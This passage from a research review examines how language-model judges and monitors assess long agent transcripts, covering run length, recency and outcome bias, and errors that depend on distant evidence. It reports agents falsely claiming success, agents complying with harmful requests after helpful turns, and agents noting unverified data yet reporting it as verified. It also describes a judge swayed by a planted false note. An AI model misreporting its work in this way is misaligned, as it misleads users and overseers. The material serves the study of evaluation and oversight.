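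The drop above 32,000 tokens is probably measured on few pairs. The longest single run, including the tool descriptions, has 29,622 tokens, so a pair can pass 32,000 only if the lengths of its two runs are added together. In four of the seven categories, even the two longest runs combined would fall short. In the other three, the average run has between 4,300 and 6,600 tokens. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of pairs at each length. With only ten pairs above 32,000 tokens, a judge with a true accuracy of 60% would get fewer than half of them right about one time in six.

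A judge that understood nothing of a long input would score about 50%, so one that does reliably worse must prefer the wrong run for some consistent reason. One possible reason comes from Wang and colleagues, who observed that when a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often favoured the agent that had completed the original request.

Sorting the pairs by number of turns instead of tokens gives a different result.

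| Turns | Language-model judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The language-model judges did better on the longest conversations than on the shortest, while the reward models did worse. The low scores at the top of the table probably reflect the content of the short conversations. In many of them, none of the tools can help with the request. Conversations in that category average 2.2 turns, and most judges scored around 60% on them. A single tool response can also be longer than twenty short messages, so a developer who wants to predict a judge's accuracy from length would have to record both turns and tokens.

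### Labelling every step

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and then asked 20 models to do the same. After a mistake, later steps that depend on it also count as wrong until the agent corrects it. The benchmark has two scores:

- Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the judge's label matches the human one.
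- First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge and the annotators put their first "wrong" label on the same step. A run also counts if neither of them finds an error.

The best judge, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, had a step accuracy of 81.6% and a first-error accuracy of 65.8%.

Fan and colleagues then looked at the longest quarter of the runs in each of their four datasets, where every judge did worse. Step accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points, depending on the judge, and first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Smaller open models generally lost more than the leading ones. The runs in these datasets are short compared with those in TrajErrBench, with the average in each dataset between about 3 and 16 agent steps.

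As in *CompliBench*, some of the gap between the two scores is arithmetic. To find the first error, a judge must pass every correct step before it and then catch the error itself. Suppose the first error is in step *k*, the judge wrongly flags a correct step with probability *f*, and it catches the error with probability *r*. If its mistakes are independent,

P(finds the first error) = *r*(1 − *f*)^(*k* − 1).

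With *r* = 80% and *f* = 5%, the judge succeeds 72% of the time when the first error is in step 3, 39% when it is in step 15, and 4% when it is in step 60. This imaginary judge reads every step equally well, however long the run is. First-error accuracy can therefore fall sharply on long runs even if the judge reads just as well, but the fall in step accuracy needs another explanation.

Comparing runs within each dataset rules out the broad type of task as the explanation for the drop in accuracy, but long runs also fail more often in three of the four datasets. In GAIA, runs with at least eight agent steps make up about a quarter of the total. By Fan and colleagues' figures, about 88% of these runs failed, compared with 67% of all GAIA runs. Even the strongest judges tended to label too many steps as correct. This bias does little harm on a successful run, where most steps are correct, but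 it lowers a judge's accuracy on a failed one. Such a judge would therefore find the longest quarter of runs harder even if length itself had no effect on it.

### Is it harder than guessing suggests?

Random guessing also becomes less accurate as runs grow. A judge that picks one of *N* steps at random finds the critical one with probability 1/*N*, which is about 11.5% for 8.7 steps and 0.8% for 119.7. Dividing a judge's accuracy by this probability shows how many times better than chance it is. The inverse of its accuracy is the size of the shortlist from which a random guess would do equally well. The table shows both measures for Opus 4.6.

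| Runs | Mean steps | Random guess | Opus 4.6 | Times better than a guess | Equivalent shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, designed teams | 8.7 | 11.5% | 46.8% | 4 | 2.1 steps |
| Customer service | 29.3 | 3.4% | 45.3% | 13 | 2.2 steps |
| Household tasks | 60.0 | 1.7% | 10.0% | 6 | 10 steps |
| Coding | 119.7 | 0.8% | 17.4% | 21 | 5.7 steps |

By this measure, Opus 4.6 did better on the longest runs than on the shortest. On the coding runs, it did as well as a judge that narrows 120 steps to about six and then guesses among them. That is much better than guessing among all 120, but a judge that is wrong about five times in six is of limited use to a developer who needs the right step.

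The multiples are upper limits because the calculation uses each set's average length. For example, two runs of 20 and 200 steps average 110 steps, which implies a 0.9% chance of guessing correctly, but the real chances are 5% and 0.5%, which average 2.75%. Guessing is therefore easier in sets with a wide spread of lengths than the table implies.

A sensible guesser would also ignore many of the steps. In a customer-service run that Qi and colleagues describe, all the agent's mistakes are in odd-numbered steps, because the even-numbered ones hold the customer's messages and the tools' responses. Guessing only among the agent's steps would double the chance of being right. In TrajErrBench, critical errors also tend to come in the middle or later part of a run, after the agent has gathered information, so a judge could rule out much of a coding run without reading it closely. Raw accuracy understates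 how well judges do on long runs because it ignores the number of possible answers, while the comparison with chance overstates it by treating every step as equally plausible.

### More mistakes to choose from

The other mistakes in a run are the steps that are hard to rule out. In Qi and colleagues' study, three annotators marked errors in 50 failed runs, ten from each of the five sets in Who&When and AgentDebugBench. A step counted as an error only if all three marked it and cited evidence. Even so, the runs averaged 7.62 errors each, more than one step in four was an error, and longer runs had more errors.

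Each run has only one critical error, but a judge could mistake the other errors for it. The agents later repaired most of these, but 31.4% still affected the outcome. The remaining 6.6% were never repaired but did no harm, such as a miscount of search results that no later decision used. To dismiss a repaired error, a judge has to find the repair, which may be many steps later. Human annotators found this difficult too. Their agreement on what became of each error was only 0.38 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

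In the detailed customer-service run, a judge has to pick out the mistake that caused the failure from among several. A customer with a budget of $200 wanted to change two flights and perhaps upgrade. At step 13, the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculation. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline requires the same cabin for every flight in a reservation. From step 33 on, it repeatedly tried payments that could not work, then passed the customer to a human. The annotators chose step 25. The earlier fee mistake did not prevent success, and the more conspicuous payment failures followed from an upgrade that the airline's rules did not allow.

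A judge that found every error in an average run and then guessed among them would name the critical one only about 13% of the time. Opus 4.6's accuracy on the coding runs is not far above that. Low exact-step accuracy is therefore compatible with good detection of individual mistakes, though nobody counted the errors in the coding runs, so we can't confirm that Opus 4.6 found them and then chose the wrong one. Developers can't infer from these scores how well a judge can tell whether a run contains an error.

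### Harder for people, and harder without the test results

Long runs are hard for people to label as well. Zhang, Yin and colleagues report that three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 runs in Who&When, and that each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Like the annotators of TrajErrBench, the experts judged from the record what would have happened if the suspected step had been corrected, rather than rerunning the agent with the correction.

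Three annotators labelled each run in TrajErrBench, and the majority decided the label. Pairwise agreement was 91.2% on the customer-service runs but only 66.7% on the coding runs. The coding figure would be even lower if Qi and colleagues had not dropped 24 of the original 110 coding runs, on which no two annotators chose the same step. These rates imply that a typical annotator matched the majority on about 96% of the customer-service runs and 83% of the coding runs. Opus 4.6's accuracy was 28 points lower on the coding runs, so uncertain labels could account for part of the drop but probably not most of it.

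The annotators also had information that the judges lacked. They knew which database entries were wrong after a customer-service run and which tests had failed after a coding run. They had suggestions from three models, which received the full run, the correct task specification and the same details of the failure. The table shows how often these suggestions matched the final labels, alongside the same models' scores as judges, when they received only the shortened run and the fact that it had failed.

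| Model | Customer service, as judge | Customer service, with failure details | Coding, as judge | Coding, with failure details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 64.5% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 76.8% | 17.4% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 53.2% | 10.5% | 55.8% |

With the extra information, GPT-5.4 matched slightly more labels on the coding runs than on customer-service runs a quarter as long. Its match rate on the same 86 coding runs rose from 10.5% to 55.8%. Some of that gain may not be real, because the annotators saw the suggestions before they decided and may have relied on them most where they were least sure. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of reading the full run from that of knowing which tests failed. But a judge that doesn't know what went wrong at the end has to work out both the symptom and the cause, and the symptom alone may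 be hard to find in a large software project. Developers who already have test results can easily try giving them to the judge.

### Lengthening the same run

The comparisons so far are between different groups of runs. To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to lengthen a run while keeping the error the same. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Paranoid Monitors* with models that monitor agents for harmful behaviour, and found that the suspicion scores for bad and benign runs converged past 50,000 tokens. This is stronger evidence than any of the curves above that length itself can hurt performance, though a monitor's suspicion score is not the same as a judge's verdict on ordinary mistakes.

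Extra text can also help if it contains evidence. *ObjexMT* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) asked models to infer a user's hidden aim from a dialogue. Average accuracy rose from 33% on the shortest quarter of dialogues to 81% on the longest, because the short dialogues contained too little evidence.

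## Do judges give too much weight to the end of a transcript?

A transcript usually ends with the agent's last few steps, its closing message and some sign of whether the task worked out. Any of these could have too much influence on a judge, and authors use the term "recency bias" loosely for three different effects:

- A late error costs more points than the same error early in the run.
- The judge accepts the agent's closing claim of success instead of checking the steps.
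- The judge marks the same steps higher or lower once it knows how the run turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias.

A judge can have one of these problems without the others, and each needs a different remedy. Removing the closing message, for example, won't help if a judge deducts too much for late errors.

The term can also mean a preference for answers labelled as newer, which is unrelated to where text appears in a transcript. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) told judges that one of two answers dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. On one set of questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 42% of the time when it had the old date and 72% when it had the new one, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports strong effects of the same kind in most of the models tested.

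### Late errors and repaired errors

The most direct evidence on late errors comes from *TrajBias* (He, 2026), which uses 2,400 pairs of coding-agent trajectories with controlled changes. Seven judges, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the runs. They penalised late errors more harshly than identical earlier ones. The project's repository gives the direction of this effect but not its size, so it may be too small to change many verdicts.

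The strongest effect in the study was a different one. Judges gave lower scores to runs in which the agent made an error and then recovered from it. He measures this with Cliff's delta, which compares two groups of scores. If *x* is the score of a randomly chosen run without such a recovery and *y* the score of one with it, then

δ = P(*x* > *y*) − P(*x* < *y*).

A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and a delta of 1 means every run in one group outscores every run in the other. The largest value in the study was 0.85, which means that, without ties, the run without a recovery would score higher in 92.5% of comparisons. Delta measures how consistently one group scores higher, but not by how much. If a judge gave every run without a recovery 8 points and every run with one 7.5, delta would be 1.

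This penalty is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges give most weight to the end. A run that recovers ends well, so a judge that ignored the earlier steps would have no reason to mark it down. Some deduction may be fair, since the mistake used up time and tokens. But suppose the agent in the lamp run had noticed the wrong item number at step 4, cancelled the return and opened the right one. A judge that penalises visible repairs could score that run below the original, in which the return is still for the wrong lamp. Using such a judge to provide a training reward would discourage the agent from correcting itself.

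Wang and colleagues read their judges' mistakes on pairs of runs with tool failures and found what looks like the opposite. The judges tended to reward an agent for retrying, even if it only repeated the call that had just failed. The two results are compatible, because a judge could prefer a run without errors to one with a repair and still be unable to tell a real repair from a futile retry.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a second test of order, using medical reasoning, in *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent*. They took short chains of clinical reasoning, meant to have two to five steps, and added wrong steps either before or after the correct ones. An 8-billion-parameter judge rated each chain on several qualities, and a formula combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Chains averaged 0.540 when the wrong steps came first and 0.477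 when they came last.

These chains differ in more than the order of their steps. Zhu and colleagues point out that wrong steps at the end may corrupt the conclusion, which would make the whole chain worse. Their formula also gives credit for a conclusion that matches the reference answer and follows from the reasoning, so a wrong ending could lose points even if the judge read every step with equal care. The formula also magnifies differences near the middle of its scale. Before this magnification, the gap of 0.063 is roughly 0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1.

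Another result from the same study is evidence against judges giving too much weight to the end. The researchers compared chains that were identical up to some point, after which one had an extra step. Adding a second step changed the value most, by an average of 0.261, while adding a fifth changed it by only 0.010.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) also found that the latest text had no extra influence, though in a different setting. Twelve models gave a series of yes-or-no verdicts on separate items within one conversation. A history of mostly "no" or mostly "yes" verdicts shifted the next verdict by about five percentage points on average. Five one-sided verdicts had the same effect whether they were at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end, or spread throughout it.

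People may overweight the end too. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), crowdworkers rated a chatbot after each turn and again after the whole conversation. Their ratings of later turns tended to predict the overall rating better than their ratings of earlier turns did. Developers who tune a judge to match people's overall ratings could therefore be training it to overweight the end. They also can't count on newer models to reduce the bias, since Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found stronger effects of evidence order in newer models than in their predecessors.

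### When the agent claims success

In the lamp run, the agent tells the customer that the blue lamp's return is open, but the shop's database holds a return for the green one. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this a false success, meaning the agent claims to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows otherwise. Among 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight model families, 36% were false successes. The share was nearly half for airline and shop tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model.

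Agents that control robots make false claims too. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), three agent set-ups claimed success in 15%, 27% and 34% of their failed attempts.

A judge that reads only the final reply has little chance of detecting a false success. Advani gave five judges the full transcript and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The table shows how well they separated false successes from real ones, measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

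| Judge | Full transcript | Without the closing message | Without any of the agent's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 |

All five judges did little better than guessing. Removing the closing message improved four of the scores, by between 0.004 and 0.076. With about 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of each score is about 0.04, so even the larger gains could be partly due to chance. If the closing claim were the main problem, removing it should have helped much more. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification helped about as much as removing the closing message, raising its score to 0.632.

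The judges failed even though the text contained useful clues. A simple classifier, trained on labelled runs to recognise telling words and word pairs, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It did much worse when trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, so it had learned patterns specific to one setting more than a general way to verify a claim.

Advani also found that judges rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent ended with confident language than when it admitted defeat. This alone does not prove a bias, because an agent's admission that it could not finish is good evidence of failure and judges should use it.

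A small rewriting test is more informative because it changes only the closing message. The test replaced the honest closing messages of failed runs with confident claims of completion, and about 20% to 25% of the judges' verdicts flipped. The word-based classifiers' verdicts flipped about as often.

Letting the judge inspect the environment may not fully protect it from a false statement. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the run. It deferred to the note and failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave a score of 0.99. The note came from outside the run, so this doesn't test the agent's own claims, but it shows a judge setting aside a fact it had just confirmed.

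### When the judge knows the outcome

Outcome bias is familiar from research on people. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the usual experiment, which goes back to Baron and Hershey in 1988. Participants rate the quality of a decision whose result depends partly on chance, learn the result, and rate the decision again. Those who lower their rating after a bad result show outcome bias, because they are blaming the decision for bad luck.

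An agent can be lucky in the same way. Suppose it issues a full refund without checking whether the customer is eligible. If the customer was owed the full amount, the outcome is correct, but if the shop should have kept a restocking fee, the refund is too large. A judge of the agent's process should flag the skipped check in both cases.

Mohammadi recorded which planted faults still led to the correct refund or escalation. Of the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, 125 did not harm the outcome and 75 made it wrong. The step-checking judge caught all 200, so a correct outcome did not keep it from noticing a fault, at least in runs of six steps. The test recorded whether the judge flagged each fault but not how much it deducted, so it cannot show whether the judge considered the harmless faults less serious.

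He did find that outcome information affected the marks for the process, but in both directions, so the effects cancelled out on average. If news of success raises a judge's process score by one point on half the runs and lowers it by one point on the other half, the average change is zero, even though every score changed for a reason unrelated to the process. Researchers should therefore also report the average size of the changes, regardless of direction, and compare it with how much the scores vary when the judge gets the same input twice.

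*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses a related term, "fallacy oversight", for when a judge ignores logical errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct.

He also reports that length had no effect on scores. This is consistent with the evidence that judges are less accurate on longer runs, since a judge could give long and short runs the same average score but be wrong more often about the long ones. It is harder to reconcile with two other findings. Wang and colleagues saw judges reward agents for unnecessary tool calls, and Advani found that judges shown only lists of tool calls took longer, more complex lists as a sign of success. The difference may be due to the kind of run or what the extra steps contain.

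### Final violations that judges excuse

In tests of whether an agent should refuse a harmful request, Wang and colleagues found that judges often failed to penalise an agent for complying with a harmful request after it had helped properly with several harmless ones. They call this "compliance inertia". If judges simply gave too much weight to the end, they should instead be especially strict about a serious mistake in the last step.

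The observation comes from reading judges' errors in a category of only 51 pairs, and the researchers do not say how often it happened. Accuracy in this category also ranged from 41% for a small Qwen model to 85% for GPT-5, so the observation is a reason for caution about some judges but does not establish a general pattern.

These judges may have been forming an overall impression of the run, in which one bad step among many good ones counts for little wherever it occurs. That would be a poor way to assess safety, because under the benchmark's rules the worst unsafe episode decides the label, however helpful the agent was before it. The coding judges in *TrajBias* scored a different kind of error, so both results could be right. Telling judges to pay more attention to early steps could correct the bias in the coding runs but worsen the bias in the safety runs.

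### When the end deserves more weight

A late error often does deserve a larger deduction, because the agent has less time to repair it. As a simple model, suppose an agent has a 5% chance of repairing an error at each later step. The chance that the error survives to the end is then

P(survives) = 0.95^*m*,

where *m* is the number of steps left. With 5 steps left it is 77%, and with 50 steps left it is 8%. Someone who knew only where the error occurred would be right to worry far more about the late one. A judge with the full transcript has better information, because it can look for the repair. Once it knows whether the agent repaired the error and what harm it did, the position should make no further difference to the score.

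Early errors can also do more damage, because later steps may build on them. An agent that misreads the request in step 2 may spend the next 100 steps on the wrong task. The repair argument therefore doesn't justify a fixed rule that later steps count more.

Signs of failure also tend to appear late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three models rate how relevant each turn in failed dialogues and agent runs from five collections was to the eventual failure. The average rating was high for only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns. The first highly rated turn came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through. If three such turns were placed at random in a 30-turn run, the first would come, on average, about a quarter of the way through.

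The raters were language models that had read the completed runs. If such models overweight the end, their ratings would make the evidence look later than it is. Baidya and colleagues also trained a monitor only on whether runs had failed, without the ratings, and its results give some support to the finding that the evidence comes late. The part of the monitor that looked for telling turns raised its estimate of failure later than a simpler predictor did, but was more accurate when it did so.

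Even if the signs of failure come late, the cause may be much earlier. A failing test at step 110 may be the first sign of a wrong edit at step 40. A judge that only has to decide whether the run failed can reasonably concentrate on the test. But if it has to identify the faulty step, or give each step its own reward, concentrating on the test will lead it to blame the wrong step.

### A test that moves only the error

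To find out whether a judge overweights late errors, researchers need to change an error's position without changing its consequences. The earlier example of 20 returns, one of them with a wrong item number, is a good starting point. For a fair comparison:

- All the items cost the same, and no later step depends on an earlier return.
- The agent looks up the item just before each return, so the evidence is always equally close to the error.
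- The agent never notices the mistake, and its closing message is the same in every copy.

Every faulty run then ends with one wrong return of the same value. If *S*(*k*) is the judge's average score when the error is in return *k*, then

late-error penalty = *S*(1) − *S*(20).

A positive result means the judge deducts more for the late error. It might do so only because it missed the early one, so the researchers should repeat the calculation for runs where it flagged both.

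The same runs can test the other two effects. Researchers could measure the influence of the closing claim by replacing the closing message with a neutral one and changing nothing else. They could measure outcome bias by telling the judge that the shop's final check had passed, that it had failed, or nothing at all, and asking it to grade only the process. They could also make copies in which the agent corrects the wrong number immediately, to test whether the judge penalises repairs and whether that penalty also depends on position.

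Part of this design already exists for speech. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares how accurately judges assess safety at the first turn and at later turns in spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. It reports large differences, which also depend on the form of the input. These dialogues are much shorter than most agent runs.

### Setting the weights by formula

Developers can also take the weighting out of the judge's hands. In turn-weighted scoring, the judge gives each turn its own score, *Q*₁ to *Q*_T, and a formula combines them:

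total = *w*₁*Q*₁ + *w*₂*Q*₂ + … + *w*_T*Q*_T, with weights that add up to 1.

Equal weights of 1/*T* give a plain average. *SKG-Eval* (2026) deliberately favours the end, on the grounds that a plain average is unfair to conversations that improve and too lenient towards those that get worse. Its weights are

*w*ᵢ = *e*^(γ(*i* − 1)) ÷ Σⱼ *e*^(γ(*j* − 1)),

where a larger γ gives later turns more weight. It also uses the slope of the scores to track whether the conversation is improving.

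*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) weights the first two turns separately, because early turns can shape a user's impression of the whole conversation. In a conversation of *T* turns, those two each get a weight of α, and each of the others gets (1 − 2α) ÷ (*T* − 2).

The table applies these formulas to a six-step run in which the faulty step scores 0 and every other step scores 1.

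| Weights | Error in step 1 | Error in step 3 | Error in step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Favouring the end, γ = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Favouring the opening, α = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The settings need to suit the length of the run. With γ = 0.5, the last ten steps of a 120-step run would carry more than 99% of the weight, and even with γ = 0.1 they would carry 63%. The last step counts *e*^(γ(*T* − 1)) times as much as the first, so a developer who wants to keep that ratio fixed has to use a smaller γ for longer runs. Gong and colleagues' formula is meant to control the weight of the opening, and they use α = 0.10 for dialogues of up to ten turns. At ten turns this is a plain average, but in a dialogue that stops after five it favours the end, giving the first two turns 10% each and the last three about 27% each.

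Fixed weights control only how the scores are combined. If the judge reads the whole transcript before scoring any turn, the closing claim and the outcome can still influence every score. *Counsel* avoids this by showing its judge only what the agent could see at each step, but this prevents the judge from considering later repairs.

Averages of any kind are also poorly suited to scoring safety. With equal weights, a dangerous command in a 100-step run lowers the score by only one point in a hundred, so the formula is lenient towards final violations, as the judges already are. Using the lowest step score as the total avoids this, but then a single false alarm can fail a whole run. If a judge wrongly fails each safe step with a 1% probability, independently of the others, it will fail about 70% of safe runs with 120 steps.

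## Why are errors that depend on distant evidence hard to catch?

Scoring a run step by step works only if the judge can recognise a bad step when it gets to one. Some bad steps look correct on their own and even next to the steps around them. They are wrong only because they conflict with something much earlier in the transcript, which may be:

- a constraint in the user's first message, such as a budget or a date
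- the result of a tool call fifty steps ago
- a limit that no single action exceeds but several small ones exceed together.

### A rule read at step 3 and broken at step 60

In another invented run, the agent works through a customer's problems with several orders one at a time. Four of the steps matter here.

| Step | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|
| 3 | The shop's returns policy, two pages long, with one line that allows only store credit for clearance items |
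| 18 | The details of one order: a kettle, $35, price code CL |
| 41 | A note from a supervisor, who lifts the clearance rule for items that arrived damaged |
| 60 | The customer dislikes the kettle's colour, and the agent refunds $35 to their card |

Step 60 looks fine. The amount matches the price, the customer asked for the money back, and the payment system accepts the refund. To flag it, the judge has to do four things:

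1. Find the rule. The kettle has not come up yet at step 3, so nothing distinguishes the line about clearance items from the rest of the policy.
2. Keep the rule in use for 57 steps, most of them about other orders.
3. Match the rule to the refund. The policy has the word "clearance", the order has "CL", and step 60 has neither.
4. Notice the supervisor's note, and work out that it doesn't cover a kettle in the wrong colour.

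If a judge managed each of these four steps 90% of the time, given that it had managed the earlier ones, it would catch the error 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Forgetting the note can also cause a false alarm. If the kettle had arrived damaged, a judge that remembered only the original rule would flag a correct refund as an error.

A cumulative limit requires the judge to remember more. Suppose refunds totaling more than $100 need a manager's approval, and the agent pays out $40 at steps 12, 35 and 60. Each refund is within the limit, and the total of $120 appears nowhere in the transcript. The judge needs all three amounts, because any two come to only $80. If it has a 90% chance of recalling each earlier refund, independently of the other, it has an 81% chance of recalling both when it reaches the third. If the agent had instead paid eleven refunds of $10, the judge would need to recall all ten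 earlier ones, and its chance of doing so would be 35%. A few lines of code can keep the running total without error, so developers who know about such a limit in advance shouldn't leave it to a judge.

Agents have similar difficulty noticing errors that look normal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) cites an experiment that injected faults into tool responses. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

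### An error as a pair of quotations

Qi and colleagues turn this kind of conflict into a definition. Their method for finding critical errors, TrajDebug, searches each step for error triggers. A trigger is

*e* = (*t*, *c*, *p*, *q*_w, *q*_r),

where *t* is the step, *q*_w is a quotation from that step containing the wrong commitment, and *q*_r is a quotation of the reference it violates. The category *c* records where the reference comes from, and *p* records what the agent was doing, such as planning or reasoning. If the model cannot quote both sides of the conflict, TrajDebug discards the trigger.

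The critical error at step 25 of the airline run described earlier fits this definition. The wrong commitment is "upgrade only the outbound flight to business", and the reference is the airline's same-cabin rule, which was in the agent's original instructions. The agent's arithmetic was correct: business class cost $282, the customer had already paid $130, and the difference of $152 was within the budget. Someone who read only the offer and the budget would therefore approve the step.

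Requiring a judge to quote both a rule and the passage that violates it makes the judge's claim easy to check and prevents the judge from inventing a rule. But the two quotations may not be enough to show the conflict. If an agent issues three $40 refunds when the limit is $100 in total, the quotations for the third refund would be "$40" and "$100 in total", which conflict only when the other two refunds are added. Omissions are also hard to show with quotations, because an agent that skips a required check leaves no wrong statement to quote.

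TrajDebug has three categories for the agent's own errors and a fourth for cases where the agent acted reasonably but the environment responded abnormally. Human annotators used the first three to label the critical errors in TrajErrBench.

| Source of the violated reference | Customer service (τ²-Bench) | Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Task conflict: the instructions, such as a constraint | 52.4% | 73.4% |
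| History conflict: earlier steps, such as a tool's output | 46.3% | 24.1% |
| Intra-step conflict: the same step | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Almost none of these errors contradict anything in the step where they occur. A judge that saw each step without the instructions or the history would have nothing to check the others against.

The categories record where the reference comes from but not how far back it is. A history conflict may involve the previous step or one from fifty steps earlier. The distance is easier to estimate for task conflicts. Coding tasks usually start with the instructions, and Qi and colleagues found that critical errors tend to come in the middle or later part of a run. An error halfway through an average coding run would therefore be about 60 steps from the instructions.

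The split between the first two categories is also uncertain. It covers only errors for which at least two of three annotators chose the same category, which happened in 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the coding runs. Pairs of annotators agreed on the category 68.9% of the time for customer service and 52.4% for coding. Some errors fit both categories. The kettle refund, for example, breaks a rule that the agent has to follow, but the agent learned of the rule from a tool.

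The distinction still matters in practice because a developer knows in advance where the instructions are and can repeat them next to each step the judge checks, as TrajDebug does. The judge may still have to find the relevant line in a long set of instructions, but the instructions are no longer far from the step being checked. With a history conflict, nobody knows in advance which earlier result the judge will need.

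### Evidence that agents leave unused

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied how often a failed run already contains evidence that contradicts its error. They had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and record where each error began, what contradicted it and how the agents reacted.

In 68 of the runs (72%), contradicting evidence appeared before the failure. In 32 of those, it appeared before the agent made the error. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one of those 19, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

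These two reactions correspond to different items in the list above. An agent that never mentions the evidence may have failed to find it or keep using it, while one that mentions it and carries on has found it but has not drawn the conclusion. Some of the judges Ghafouri tested also failed in this second way.

The annotator estimated that an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the runs. Nobody reran the agents with such a judge, so this is only an upper limit on what a judge could do if it noticed the evidence. The annotator was also a language model reading long transcripts, and no human checked its labels. It may have missed distant contradictions for the same reasons that judges do, in which case 72% is too low, or it may have reported conflicts that were not real.

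### When the user changes the plan

Sometimes the judge must account for a later message that changes an earlier request. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train for Friday, and several turns later changes the day to Saturday. One agent books the Friday train. Another searches for Saturday, finds no seats and tells the user. Only the first run ends with a booking, but the second agent followed the user's current request.

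Weak judges on Plan-RewardBench often preferred the first kind of agent. Wang and colleagues suggest that these judges reward completed tool calls even if the user no longer wants the result.

The paper does not report how often this happened, and the benchmark has no separate score for it. The closest figures are for the benchmark's hardest multi-turn planning tasks, where the best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose the better run 68.8% of the time, compared with 45.8% for GPT-5 and 47.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. On the easier multi-turn tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini scored 64.0% and 66.4%. But the hard set has only 73 pairs, too few to distinguish GPT-5 or Gemini from guessing, and it mixes outdated plans with other flaws, such as invented facts and redundant calls.

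Some of the losing runs also contain deliberately subtle errors. Wang and colleagues made these by changing a few words in the agent's messages in a high-scoring run, for example so that the agent followed an outdated constraint, while leaving the recorded tool calls and responses unchanged. A judge that pays attention mainly to the tool calls would rate the two runs as equally good.

A judge could score the outdated plan higher because it missed the change, or because it detected the change but gave more credit for a finished booking. Researchers could distinguish these causes by having the judge list the user's current requirements before it gives a verdict. If it lists Saturday and still scores the Friday booking higher, better memory won't help, and the developer needs to change the grading instructions.

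### Keeping a record of facts and commitments

One way to help a judge remember is to write down the important facts as the conversation goes on and check each new turn against the list. *SKG-Eval*, whose formula for weighting later turns appeared earlier, does this for dialogues. It stores the facts in a knowledge graph, a network in which things are points and the relations between them are labelled links. For each turn:

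1. A small language model converts the reply into triples of subject, relation and object. It also labels each one, for example as a statement or a piece of advice, and notes whether the subject can have several such values or only one.
2. A program merges different names for the same thing by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
3. The program compares each new triple with the older ones that involve the same thing. It looks for negations, opposites, different numbers and incompatible values.
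4. It assigns each conflict a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The turn's logic score is 1 minus the highest *c*.

In the authors' example, an assistant states in its first turn that skipping breakfast slows metabolism. In its fourth, it states that skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate. The program matches "metabolic rate" with "metabolism", detects the negation and assigns a confidence of 0.95, so the logic score is 0.05. The reply is relevant (0.80) and fits the topic (1.00), and the weighted average is still

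0.5 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.615,

which is above the pass mark of 0.60. To prevent this, a further rule limits any turn with a strong contradiction to 0.40. Without that rule, the method would have found the contradiction and passed the turn anyway.

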